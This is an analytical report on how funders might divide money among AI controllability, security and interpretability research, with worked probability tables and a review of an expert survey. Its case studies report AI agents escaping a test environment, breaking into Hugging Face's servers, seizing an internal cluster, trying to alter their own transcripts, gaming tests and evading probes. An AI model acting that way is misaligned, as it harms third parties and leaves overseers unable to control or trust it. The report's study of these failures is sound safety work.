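A fluent description can be wrong, because training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that the tool can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that no one can trace which part of an activation led to which claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anyone who uses the tool should do the same, which adds to the resources it requires.

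Other comparisons are less useful for deciding budgets. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers by measuring how small changes there would affect later layers. Their version discards the noisiest measurements and finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. But all three lenses are interpretability tools, so the comparison doesn't show funders whether any of them works better than asking the model or reading its reasoning.

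### How research teams changed their priorities

In April 2025 Amodei thought the field was close to a breakthrough. He said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model, within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready, so he urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability.

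The DeepMind team drew a different lesson from its work and turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer AI models to solving specific safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up on full reverse-engineering when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, and he and his colleagues announced the team's change of direction that December. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the real goal, such as stopping a model from recognising a test. It had previously judged autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, which taught it little about whether they were useful.

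They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail. This means spending less of a research budget on large autoencoders and more on comparisons.

Anthropic's team later made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how models work, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now works on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of incidents, alongside basic research into how models think.

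Lindsey also judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found that some training, such as practice in giving ethical advice, carries over to very different situations. Both can be true if a few methods generalise well and most do not. Knowing in advance which methods will work would help developers greatly. Lindsey's team hopes to learn this from the model's internals, but no one has yet shown that it can be done reliably.

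Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one critic argued that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and that a ten-year limit on results would rule out such discoveries. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, supports the new approach but warns that the approach has no clear way to detect when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal.

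If the two companies spend less on complete understanding, other funders who support it are less likely to duplicate their spending. The work may also be harder than it looked in 2024. There was still plenty of it in 2025, when *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of Arb Research's review, listed 33 papers on reverse engineering, compared with 11 on detecting lies and 9 on extracting what a model knows. Funding a few long-term projects with independent reviewers would be a reasonable bet, but there is no strong case for returning the whole field to its earlier programme.

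### Evidence that does not depend on a model's words

The main argument for more money is that models' words and behaviour are becoming less reliable as evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that the agents had written. Henry reports that the agents had looked for ways to alter or delete their transcripts, and that METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful alterations.

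As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals. OpenAI told METR that the model was no longer available even to its own researchers. A larger research budget would not have solved that problem, because companies would first have to keep the models involved in serious incidents and give investigators access to them.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, tools that read activations will become more valuable even without improving.

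A model could learn to fool these tools too. Bailey and colleagues, whose work Henry discusses, got a probe to miss every bad case, but only when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training. A company can prevent some of this by keeping its probes secret and not training models against them. A similar danger appeared in Google's accidental experiment, where pressure on a model's written reasoning made the reasoning less honest.

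Outside researchers can do much of this work on models with public weights, and Amodei points out that many parts of it do not need huge amounts of compute. The largest public models do need a lot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Just storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, nearly half the size of the cluster that CAIS shares among outside safety researchers. Grants of compute could therefore make a real difference to research on the largest models, while research on small models mostly needs people.

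### Incomplete explanations

Critics of interpretability point out that its explanations cover only a small part of what a model does. If researchers can read 3% of a model's features and find no sign of deception, any deception may be in the other 97%, so they cannot certify that the model is safe.

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argues that models can be understood more completely. Its 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This would be a remarkable change from the jumble that Anthropic found. But Henry notes that Goodfire bases its numbers on preliminary audits, hand-picked its one example from a trillion-parameter model, and has not started full audits at that scale. Outsiders can check the claim because the models' weights are public, and a modest grant would be well spent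 on this.

A partial explanation of a model can still be valuable. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers needed to understand only one aspect of the model to show that a perfect test score was misleading. Nanda argues more broadly that interpretability can be one layer of defence among several, and is worth having if it catches some things the other layers miss.

How much a probe adds to a monitor that reads written reasoning depends on how many of the same cases they miss. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions and the probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 8%. If the probe misses every case that the monitor misses, the two together still miss 20%. Few studies measure this overlap, although it matters more to a developer than the accuracy of either tool alone.

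Incomplete explanations of what happens inside a model are a good reason not to use a scan that finds no problems to justify releasing a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason not to fund tools for investigations and monitoring.

### Cheaper methods

A second objection is that simpler methods often do the same job. A developer can question a model, change the wording of a test, search its training data or read its reasoning without a specialist in neural networks. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) supports interpretability but concedes that current methods rarely turn understanding into action.

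In the DeepMind result, a linear probe performed best, and probes read a model's activations just as autoencoders do. The result is therefore evidence against spending heavily on autoencoders for that task. It is sometimes cited in support of this objection, but it doesn't count against looking inside models in general. Probes are also among the safety tools that need the least compute to run.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that the comparison is unfair because interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, and others then judge them against simple methods that don't require it. Only work that beats those methods on today's tasks survives, even if other work would have produced more understanding. This is a reasonable worry about basic research, which may take years to become useful. It is less convincing for a tool that a company wants to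 use now, because the company has no reason to pay more for the same result.

A funder could address both concerns by asking applied projects to compare their results with a simple baseline, and by judging basic projects on whether they make correct predictions about models the researchers have not yet studied.

### Helping to build stronger models

Findings about how models work can also help people make them more capable. Anthropic's interpretability researchers described "induction heads", a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) designed a new building block for language models, partly by testing whether it could do the same thing.

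Companies have commercial reasons to look for more uses for interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a "unique advantage" from it, especially in industries that value explanations. The law requires an explanation for some mortgage decisions, for example. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. It is unclear from the talks alone whether OpenAI mainly wanted safer models, stronger ones or both.

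One reply is that interpretability has probably contributed little to progress in capabilities. Far more people work directly on making models stronger, and the field's best-known safety results, such as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, did not make the model more capable. Commercial use can also help safety by making companies willing to pay for tools they would otherwise neglect. Amodei uses the prospect of competition in this way, telling rivals who dislike Anthropic's plans to invest more themselves.

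This reply is fairly strong for the field as a whole but does not cover every project. A method that predicts how training will change a model could help a developer remove deception, or equally to train a model that is better at hacking. Interpretability teams inside AI companies may also feel pressure to help the colleagues who build products. A philanthropist can avoid much of this risk by favouring work with a narrower use, such as testing whether a deception probe still works on a model trying to evade it. Companies will pay for research that improves their products anyway.

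## How the three fields depend on one another

A company can spend heavily on controllability, security and interpretability and still get little safety, because what each field achieves depends on the other two. Different budgets are needed when two protections must both work than when one can make up for the other's failure.

### Security and controllability

Much of what keeps a commercial model under control is outside its weights. Customers reach the model through the developer's servers, where it runs with standing instructions, filters and monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) measured how often a model attacked computers outside its task during a hacking test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without these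 safeguards, even before retraining it.

An attacker can also alter the weights and leave them in place. The company would then keep relying on test results for a model it no longer runs. A cryptographic signature lets the company check before each run that the weights are the ones it tested, which takes far less compute than repeating the tests. A signature does not help if the attacker planted a behaviour through the training data before the tests.

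Security in turn depends on controllability, because a company's own models can attack it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI also plans to defend its network by having its models continuously attack the boundaries to find gaps. A model that cheats on tests might cheat here too, for example by reporting that a boundary is sound without really trying to cross it.

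Limiting what a model can access is both a security measure and a control measure. A sandbox without internet access restricts what a hacker who has taken over the model can do, and also what the model can do if it pursues a goal nobody gave it. In its risk report, Anthropic counts both such sandboxes and weight security among its safeguards against misaligned models.

Separate budgets can lead a company to underfund measures like this. Suppose a better enclosure costs £1 million and brings 6 units of benefit to security and 5 to controllability, while the threshold for funding is 8 units per £1 million, as in the earlier example. A security team and a controllability team would each turn it down, even though the combined benefit of 11 units exceeds the threshold.

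### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability mainly contributes evidence about whether other protections work, and does not itself stop a model from doing anything. Developers need this evidence because a badly behaved model may recognise a test and pass it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, since its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

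Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a harmful hidden aim. All harmless models would pass the developer's behavioural test, but so would 80% of harmful ones, so a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8%. The developer then examines the model's activations with a tool that clears 95% of harmless models and 40% of harmful ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, passing both lowers the estimate to about 3.6%. The tool can therefore more than halve the estimated risk even though it misses 40% of harmful models. But it doesn't make anyone safer if the developer would release the model regardless of the result.

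Interpretability researchers also need controllability researchers to build models with known faults. They can show that a tool works only by testing it on a fault they know is there, as Anthropic did in its exercise with a model that had a hidden aim.

For security, interpretability offers a possible way to find behaviour planted through poisoned training data, and probes may help to flag hostile requests.

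Security protects the evidence that auditors use. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach says that agents tried to erase or alter their own records, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records its graders and monitors read. METR found that some alterations succeeded. The two findings could both be right if they concern different copies of the records. Either way, investigators need a copy that the model cannot write to, and keeping one costs little compared with almost anything else in a safety budget.

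### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives one account of how the three fields fit together. Arb Research lists it as Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work.

The paper treats misuse and misalignment separately. To prevent misuse, a developer identifies its model's dangerous capabilities, then uses security, access restrictions, monitoring and safety training to keep them from people who would abuse them. For misalignment, the paper proposes two lines of defence. The first is to try to train a well-behaved model with the help of scalable oversight. The second, in case that fails, is to monitor the model and restrict its access so that even a misaligned model can do little harm. Interpretability strengthens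 both lines of defence rather than forming a third.

Training and outside restrictions therefore back each other up, but only while no one else has a copy of the developer's model. Theft defeats both, so the rest of the plan depends on keeping the weights secure.

Sharing tools between the fields saves money but creates a weakness. If a developer uses the same interpretability tool to improve a model's training and to monitor the finished model, a blind spot in the tool weakens both defences.

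### Protections that must all hold

Suppose a company is safe only if its weights stay secure, its restrictions on the model hold and its tests find any serious fault. The probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. The company can afford to raise one of the probabilities by 0.1:

| Improvement | Chance that all three hold | Gain |
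|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 | – |
| Weight security, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.480 | 0.048 |
| Restrictions, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486 | 0.054 |
| Tests, from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | 0.072 |

The gain from improving one link is the size of the improvement multiplied by the probabilities of the other links. Improving each link by the same amount would therefore bring the largest gain at the weakest link, because the product of the other links' probabilities is highest there.

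Here, improving the tests does 1.5 times as much good as improving weight security by the same amount, so the next money should go to the tests unless improving them costs more than 1.5 times as much. If the improvement cost £3 million for the tests and £1 million for weight security, weight security would be the better purchase, with a gain of 0.048 per £1 million against 0.024 for the tests. Deciding where to spend therefore requires estimating the cost of strengthening the weakest link as well as identifying it.

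Each improvement also makes the others more valuable. Once weight security has risen to 1.0, the same improvement to the tests adds 0.08 instead of 0.072. A donor to interpretability therefore gets more for the same money if someone else is funding security, which gives funders who specialise in different fields a reason to share their plans.

### Protections that back one another up

If either of two protections is enough to prevent harm, as with the probe and the monitor in the previous section, harm can occur only when both fail at once. Two protections that each fail 20% of the time fail together 4% of the time if their failures are independent, 10% if half of each one's failures coincide with the other's, and 20% if they always fail in the same cases.

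Making protections more different can therefore do more good than making them more reliable. If a company had two completely overlapping protections and improved one until it failed only 10% of the time, both could still fail together up to 10% of the time. If the company instead replaced one with an independent protection that was no more reliable, both would fail together only 4% of the time.

When protections back each other up, there is also no general reason to favour the weakest one. Suppose an enclosure fails 10% of the time and an independent monitor fails 40% of the time, so that both fail together 4% of the time. Cutting the enclosure's failure rate by five percentage points lowers this to 2%, while cutting the monitor's by five points lowers it only to 3.5%. The reduction is four times as large when the stronger protection is improved. However, five points are usually harder to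 gain in a protection that already works well, and halving either failure rate would have the same effect, so the choice should depend on what each improvement costs.

In practice, safeguards often share points of failure. One model may watch another that learned from the same data and has the same blind spots, or one manager may have the power to switch off several safeguards. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal because no single control is fully reliable. That is good advice, but independence is difficult to measure, and the number of safeguards doesn't show how many would fail together.

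### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the two models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Nearly 700 agents took part without human direction, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*.

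The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It locked away the research model's weights after the breach and paused some training.

The breach had causes in both controllability and security. During training, OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded agents for cheating by probing the computers around them, and this behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The test then gave the agents a reason to try it. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in messages to one another. Some agents refused to join in, and one described what the others were doing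 as clearly unethical. Many others continued for days after finding the right answer because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

The enclosure failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the enclosure shared with other work. OpenAI had also switched off its filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and had not applied its usual customer safeguards to the tests. It monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests.

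On paper, OpenAI had several protections that backed one another up, but many of them were missing at the same time because this was an internal test. If three independent protections each fail 20% of the time, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. If two of them are missing, the chance of failure rises to 20%. Most of the benefit of backups can therefore disappear even though each protection works as well as before.

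OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but a little generous, because OpenAI studied the incident and then improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour.

An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and getting online. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. They closed the known gaps and testing resumed two days later, but the agents were back online by 8 July. OpenAI did not detect the wider activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)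 concludes that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

Detection and response must both work. Suppose monitors catch 95% of dangerous episodes but staff stop only half of those in time, or 47.5% of all dangerous episodes. Perfect detection would raise this to 50%, while stopping 90% of detected episodes in time would raise it to 85.5%.

The weakest parts of OpenAI's defences in July were probably its monitoring coverage and its response to alerts, and improving them did not require a research breakthrough. OpenAI could extend its existing monitors, as it has since done, and give staff clear authority to stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A large grant for new methods of detecting misbehaviour would have done little to prevent this breach.

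Once OpenAI has fixed those weaknesses, the most serious one left may be training that rewards cheating, because companies will keep testing models with some safeguards off, and the model's own behaviour matters more in those tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers some support for this. It attributes break-ins by Anthropic's models, and an incident at UK AISI, to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the break-ins, Claude reached the internet through a mistake in an outside company's test environment. At UK AISI, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so stronger containment would not have stopped it from taking actions that nobody had authorised.

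### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its latest models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of the eight claims supporting this are that the models probably have no strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

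In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

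In this case, roughly three protections could each prevent a catastrophe: the model may be unable to cause one, it may have no harmful aim, or safeguards may stop it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, a 20% chance that it is seriously misaligned and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the risk is 0.08%. If a later model is certainly capable enough, the risk rises to 8%, even though the company's safety work is as good as before.

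The true increase would probably be larger, because the three are not independent. A more capable model is also better at recognising tests and getting round safeguards. If the chance of serious misalignment rose to 30% and the chance that safeguards fail rose to 60%, the risk would be 18%.

Anthropic's capability research is therefore removing the strongest protection in the company's case. Safety researchers cannot restore it, although the company could keep it for longer by developing models more slowly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk,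 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Current models are fairly safe because their capabilities are limited, so the company shouldn't base its budget on today's low risk or spend most of it on methods that fit only these models. It should strengthen the protections it will need once models are too capable for those limits to keep them safe, and it should start before then because the work takes time. METR's doubts suggest prioritizing better monitoring and better evidence about whether a model is misaligned. Interpretability could help with the evidence.

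This case is weaker evidence about Anthropic than the breach is about OpenAI. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

### Secrecy and research access

Outside reviewers need information that a company has good reasons to protect. METR's work at Anthropic shows that better access can shift this conflict from what reviewers see to what evidence they can publish. For the October review, METR saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

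The November conclusions therefore rest on much better evidence, but readers can check less of it. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Any company could grant this right with almost no harm to its security. But other researchers still cannot look for mistakes in evidence they have not seen, so the right doesn't fully answer Cotra's argument that no one can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

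On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also provided computers and office space, and that it has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. Having METR staff work on Anthropic's computers makes it easier to keep sensitive data inside the company. The arrangement is good for auditing, but it does not help a university researcher with a new interpretability method.

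A company might reply that every extra person with access to the weights is a risk. In an invented example, each such person has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a leak, and the company considers admitting 20 outside researchers:

| Staff with access to the weights | Yearly chance of a leak | With 20 outside researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.1% | 19.8% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

Giving outside researchers access adds almost the same risk, just under two percentage points, whether a company has already cut access to 20 people or still gives it to 200. The company with 20 could truthfully say that the researchers would nearly double its risk, while the company with 200 could say that they would barely change it. Companies should compare the increase in percentage points with the value of the research, because the relative increase makes outside access look more dangerous than it is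 when security is good.

Companies can also let researchers study a model without giving them a copy of its weights. A researcher could send an experiment to the company, which would run it in its own secure environment and return only the results. This would be slower than working with the weights directly, and someone would have to check that the results contained nothing sensitive, but it would let many more people take part.

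OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach shows how a security plan can obstruct research when it doesn't provide for it. OpenAI sensibly quarantined the research model's weights, but afterwards even its own researchers could not use the model. Giving a few vetted investigators an isolated copy would have kept the model contained and let them study why it behaved as it did.

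## How funders and experts rank research areas

Few funders can measure what another million pounds would achieve in a field, so many estimate it by scoring the field on importance, tractability and neglectedness. This method was made popular by effective altruists, people who try to find the ways of giving that do the most good.

### What the three scores estimate

Importance is the benefit of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that another £1 million represents, which is larger when a problem receives little. Multiplying them gives the marginal return, because the middle terms cancel:

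benefit per £1m = (benefit ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase) × (% increase ÷ £1m)

Suppose that solving a problem would bring 1,000 units of benefit, that each 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of the problem, and that it now receives £20 million a year. Another £1 million is a 5% increase, so it would solve 0.5% of the problem and bring 5 units of benefit. If the problem already received £100 million a year, the same £1 million would bring only 1 unit.

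Hardly anyone has numbers like these, so most people score each factor out of five or ten. This is quicker, but the result is no longer an estimate of benefit per pound. Some funders skip the scores and ask about the marginal return directly. One fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it considers how a group might use additional funding as well as how cost-effective its existing work is.

### Dividing a budget with logarithms

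In a simple model for turning these scores into budget shares, the benefit from each field is its weight multiplied by the natural logarithm of its budget. Each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, and the next £1 million adds a benefit of roughly the weight divided by the budget in millions of pounds. The weight represents importance times tractability, and dividing by the budget accounts for neglectedness.

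A funder should move money between fields until the next £1 million would do equal good in each, which happens when the budgets are proportional to the weights. With invented weights of 3, 2 and 1, a total of £60 million divides into £30 million, £20 million and £10 million:

| Field | Weight | Current budget | Benefit of the next £1m | Best budget | Benefit of the next £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
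| Controllability | 3 | £40m | 0.075 | £30m | 0.1 |
| Security | 2 | £15m | 0.13 | £20m | 0.1 |
| Interpretability | 1 | £5m | 0.2 | £10m | 0.1 |

In this example, interpretability has the lowest weight but is the best place for the next £1 million, because its budget is furthest below its proper share.

The model assumes that the fields don't affect one another, but they do in the example of protections that must all hold. It also makes the first pound infinitely valuable, so it can't describe a team that achieves little until it reaches a critical mass. It assumes that every field can find people to fund. The budgets also have to include everyone's spending. If companies' unrecorded spending on a field is nine times the recorded total, the funder will estimate the value of the next £1 million at ten times its true value. Interpretability is especially prone to this mistake because its recorded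 grants are tiny and company budgets are unknown.

In the model, moderate errors in the weights do little harm. A funder who ignored the weights and gave each field £20 million would need only about 9% more money to do as much good as with the best division. If returns are even roughly logarithmic, an approximate ranking is good enough for most purposes, and the most harmful error is leaving a field with almost nothing.

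### The 2025 expert survey

The most detailed attempt to score AI safety research comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 53 took part, about one in ten. They chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them, producing 546 assessments, about five per area.

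Respondents rated their agreement with two claims about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance claim was that solving the area's main challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability claim was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

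They left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. These included every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and systems other than language models. Of the remaining 76, the top five were:

- forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow (21.25)
- testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (20.22)
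- testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion (20.19)
- overseeing and monitoring AI agents (19.70)
- testing hacking ability (19.13)

Research on groups of interacting agents also ranked highly, with all six of its areas in the top 18. General theory about how neural networks learn came last. The study of how training algorithms search for good weights had the lowest score, 4.67.

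Respondents disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically, then about analysing features and circuits inside models, and then about data centre security. They agreed most about detecting hidden abilities, which was also the area that the most people (16) rated.

### Where the three fields came

Each of the three fields has areas near the top of the ranking and others well down it:

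| Rank out of 76 | Area | Field | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | Controllability | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 8 | Security where many agents interact | Security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | Interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | Controllability | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
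| 23 | Confidential computing and isolation | Security | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 |
| 32 | Debate | Controllability | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 39 | Getting models to reveal what they know | Interpretability | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| 44 | Access control | Security | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | Interpretability | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

The category averages are close together. Interpretability and transparency averages 13.5, hardware and infrastructure security 13.4, cybersecurity for AI models 12.8, and scalable oversight 11.8. Scores within the interpretability category alone run from 10.9 to 17.5. The survey is therefore of little use to a donor for choosing between the three fields, but of some use for choosing projects within one.

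For the security areas with low tractability scores, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years.

### How far to trust the scores

Only three people rated the second-ranked area, tests for knowledge of weapons. If one of them had given it a point less on both questions, it would have fallen to 14th. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. Their published list of the 15 most promising areas is supposed to include only those that scored at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th scored 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.

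Respondents chose which categories to rate, so different people rated different fields. If interpretability researchers rate more strictly than people who design tests, the ranking will favour tests even if both kinds of work are equally valuable. Researchers may also overrate their own specialities, which is impossible to check because the survey was anonymous. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government.

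Multiplying the ratings is also hard to justify, because "strongly agree" is not a quantity and the order of the areas can depend on how the answers are numbered. The survey numbers them 1 to 5, which gives access control a score of 13.06 and tamper-proof hardware 12.76. If they were numbered 0 to 4, tamper-proof hardware would rank higher, with 6.61 to access control's 6.56.

More seriously, agreement measures how sure people are that an area would help, not how much it would help. Someone certain of a modest reduction in risk would give a 5, while someone who saw a one-in-three chance of an enormous reduction might give a 2. The scale also compresses large differences. The top area scores about 4.5 times as much as the bottom one, but its value per pound could be hundreds of times greater.

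Averaging hides risky but promising areas for a similar reason. If half the experts give an area 5 and half give it 1, it gets the same 3 as an area that everyone finds mediocre. *Our grantmaking process* describes the opposite approach, "hits-based giving", in which a fund accepts a high risk of failure for a chance of a very large success. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and grants already discourage ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that attempts to reverse-engineer models had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on them could have done something else. Experts disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis, so an average of their ratings cannot settle how promising it is.

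The survey did not ask about neglectedness. The tractability question covers part of it, since another $10 million should achieve less in an area that is already well funded, but respondents could account for this only if they knew the area's budget. The survey also did not ask whether the research would help build stronger models. One respondent raised this worry about the top-ranked area, because learning to forecast models' abilities could also help companies produce them.

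Respondents also rated each area separately, as if its value did not depend on the others. Four of the top five areas involve forecasting or testing what models can do, so a funder who supported only those five would learn a lot about the dangers but have few ways to address them.

### What has changed since

Later events supported some of the survey's judgements. Respondents rated validating and applying interpretability methods far above feature and circuit analysis, months before Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change of priorities. They also rated research on groups of agents highly, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach.

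Other parts are out of date. Tests of AI's ability to do AI research received too few ratings to be ranked, yet by late 2026 METR considered that ability central to Anthropic's risk. Governments and companies have also put a lot of effort into testing models' hacking skills, so another $10 million probably adds less there than it would have in early 2025.

The two-year horizon also favours some kinds of work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview from about 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute says the best choice of research depends on when human-level AI will arrive. If it is five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making systems more transparent. With thirty years, they could do more theory. The survey's low scores for theory therefore partly reflect its two-year horizon,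 although a funder who expects very capable AI within a few years would have good reason to choose that horizon.

The same interview describes safety research on neural networks as a risky investment, on the grounds that human-level AI would probably have a quite different design. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks, so a funder who had relied on this forecast to avoid such research would have missed some of the most useful work of the decade.

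### Lists of priorities without rankings

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft that combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* with research agendas from governments, companies and academics. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds to record points of broad agreement.

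Agreement among so many people from rival companies and countries is better evidence that a topic matters than three or four ratings. But people seeking consensus tend to keep any topic that nobody objects to, and the result is a long list with no scores. A funder can use the list to check for gaps, but not to decide whether to spend £1 million on monitoring AI agents or protecting model weights.

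The 2026 edition, by Casper and Mindermann, is more selective and names three critical priorities: preventing and withstanding misuse, making models with public weights safer, and finding tests and controls that work on models able to undermine them. It also adds society's resilience to AI failures as a fourth main area of research, because efforts to prevent them have left gaps. The 2025 survey deliberately excluded most such work by concentrating on the model and its immediate surroundings.

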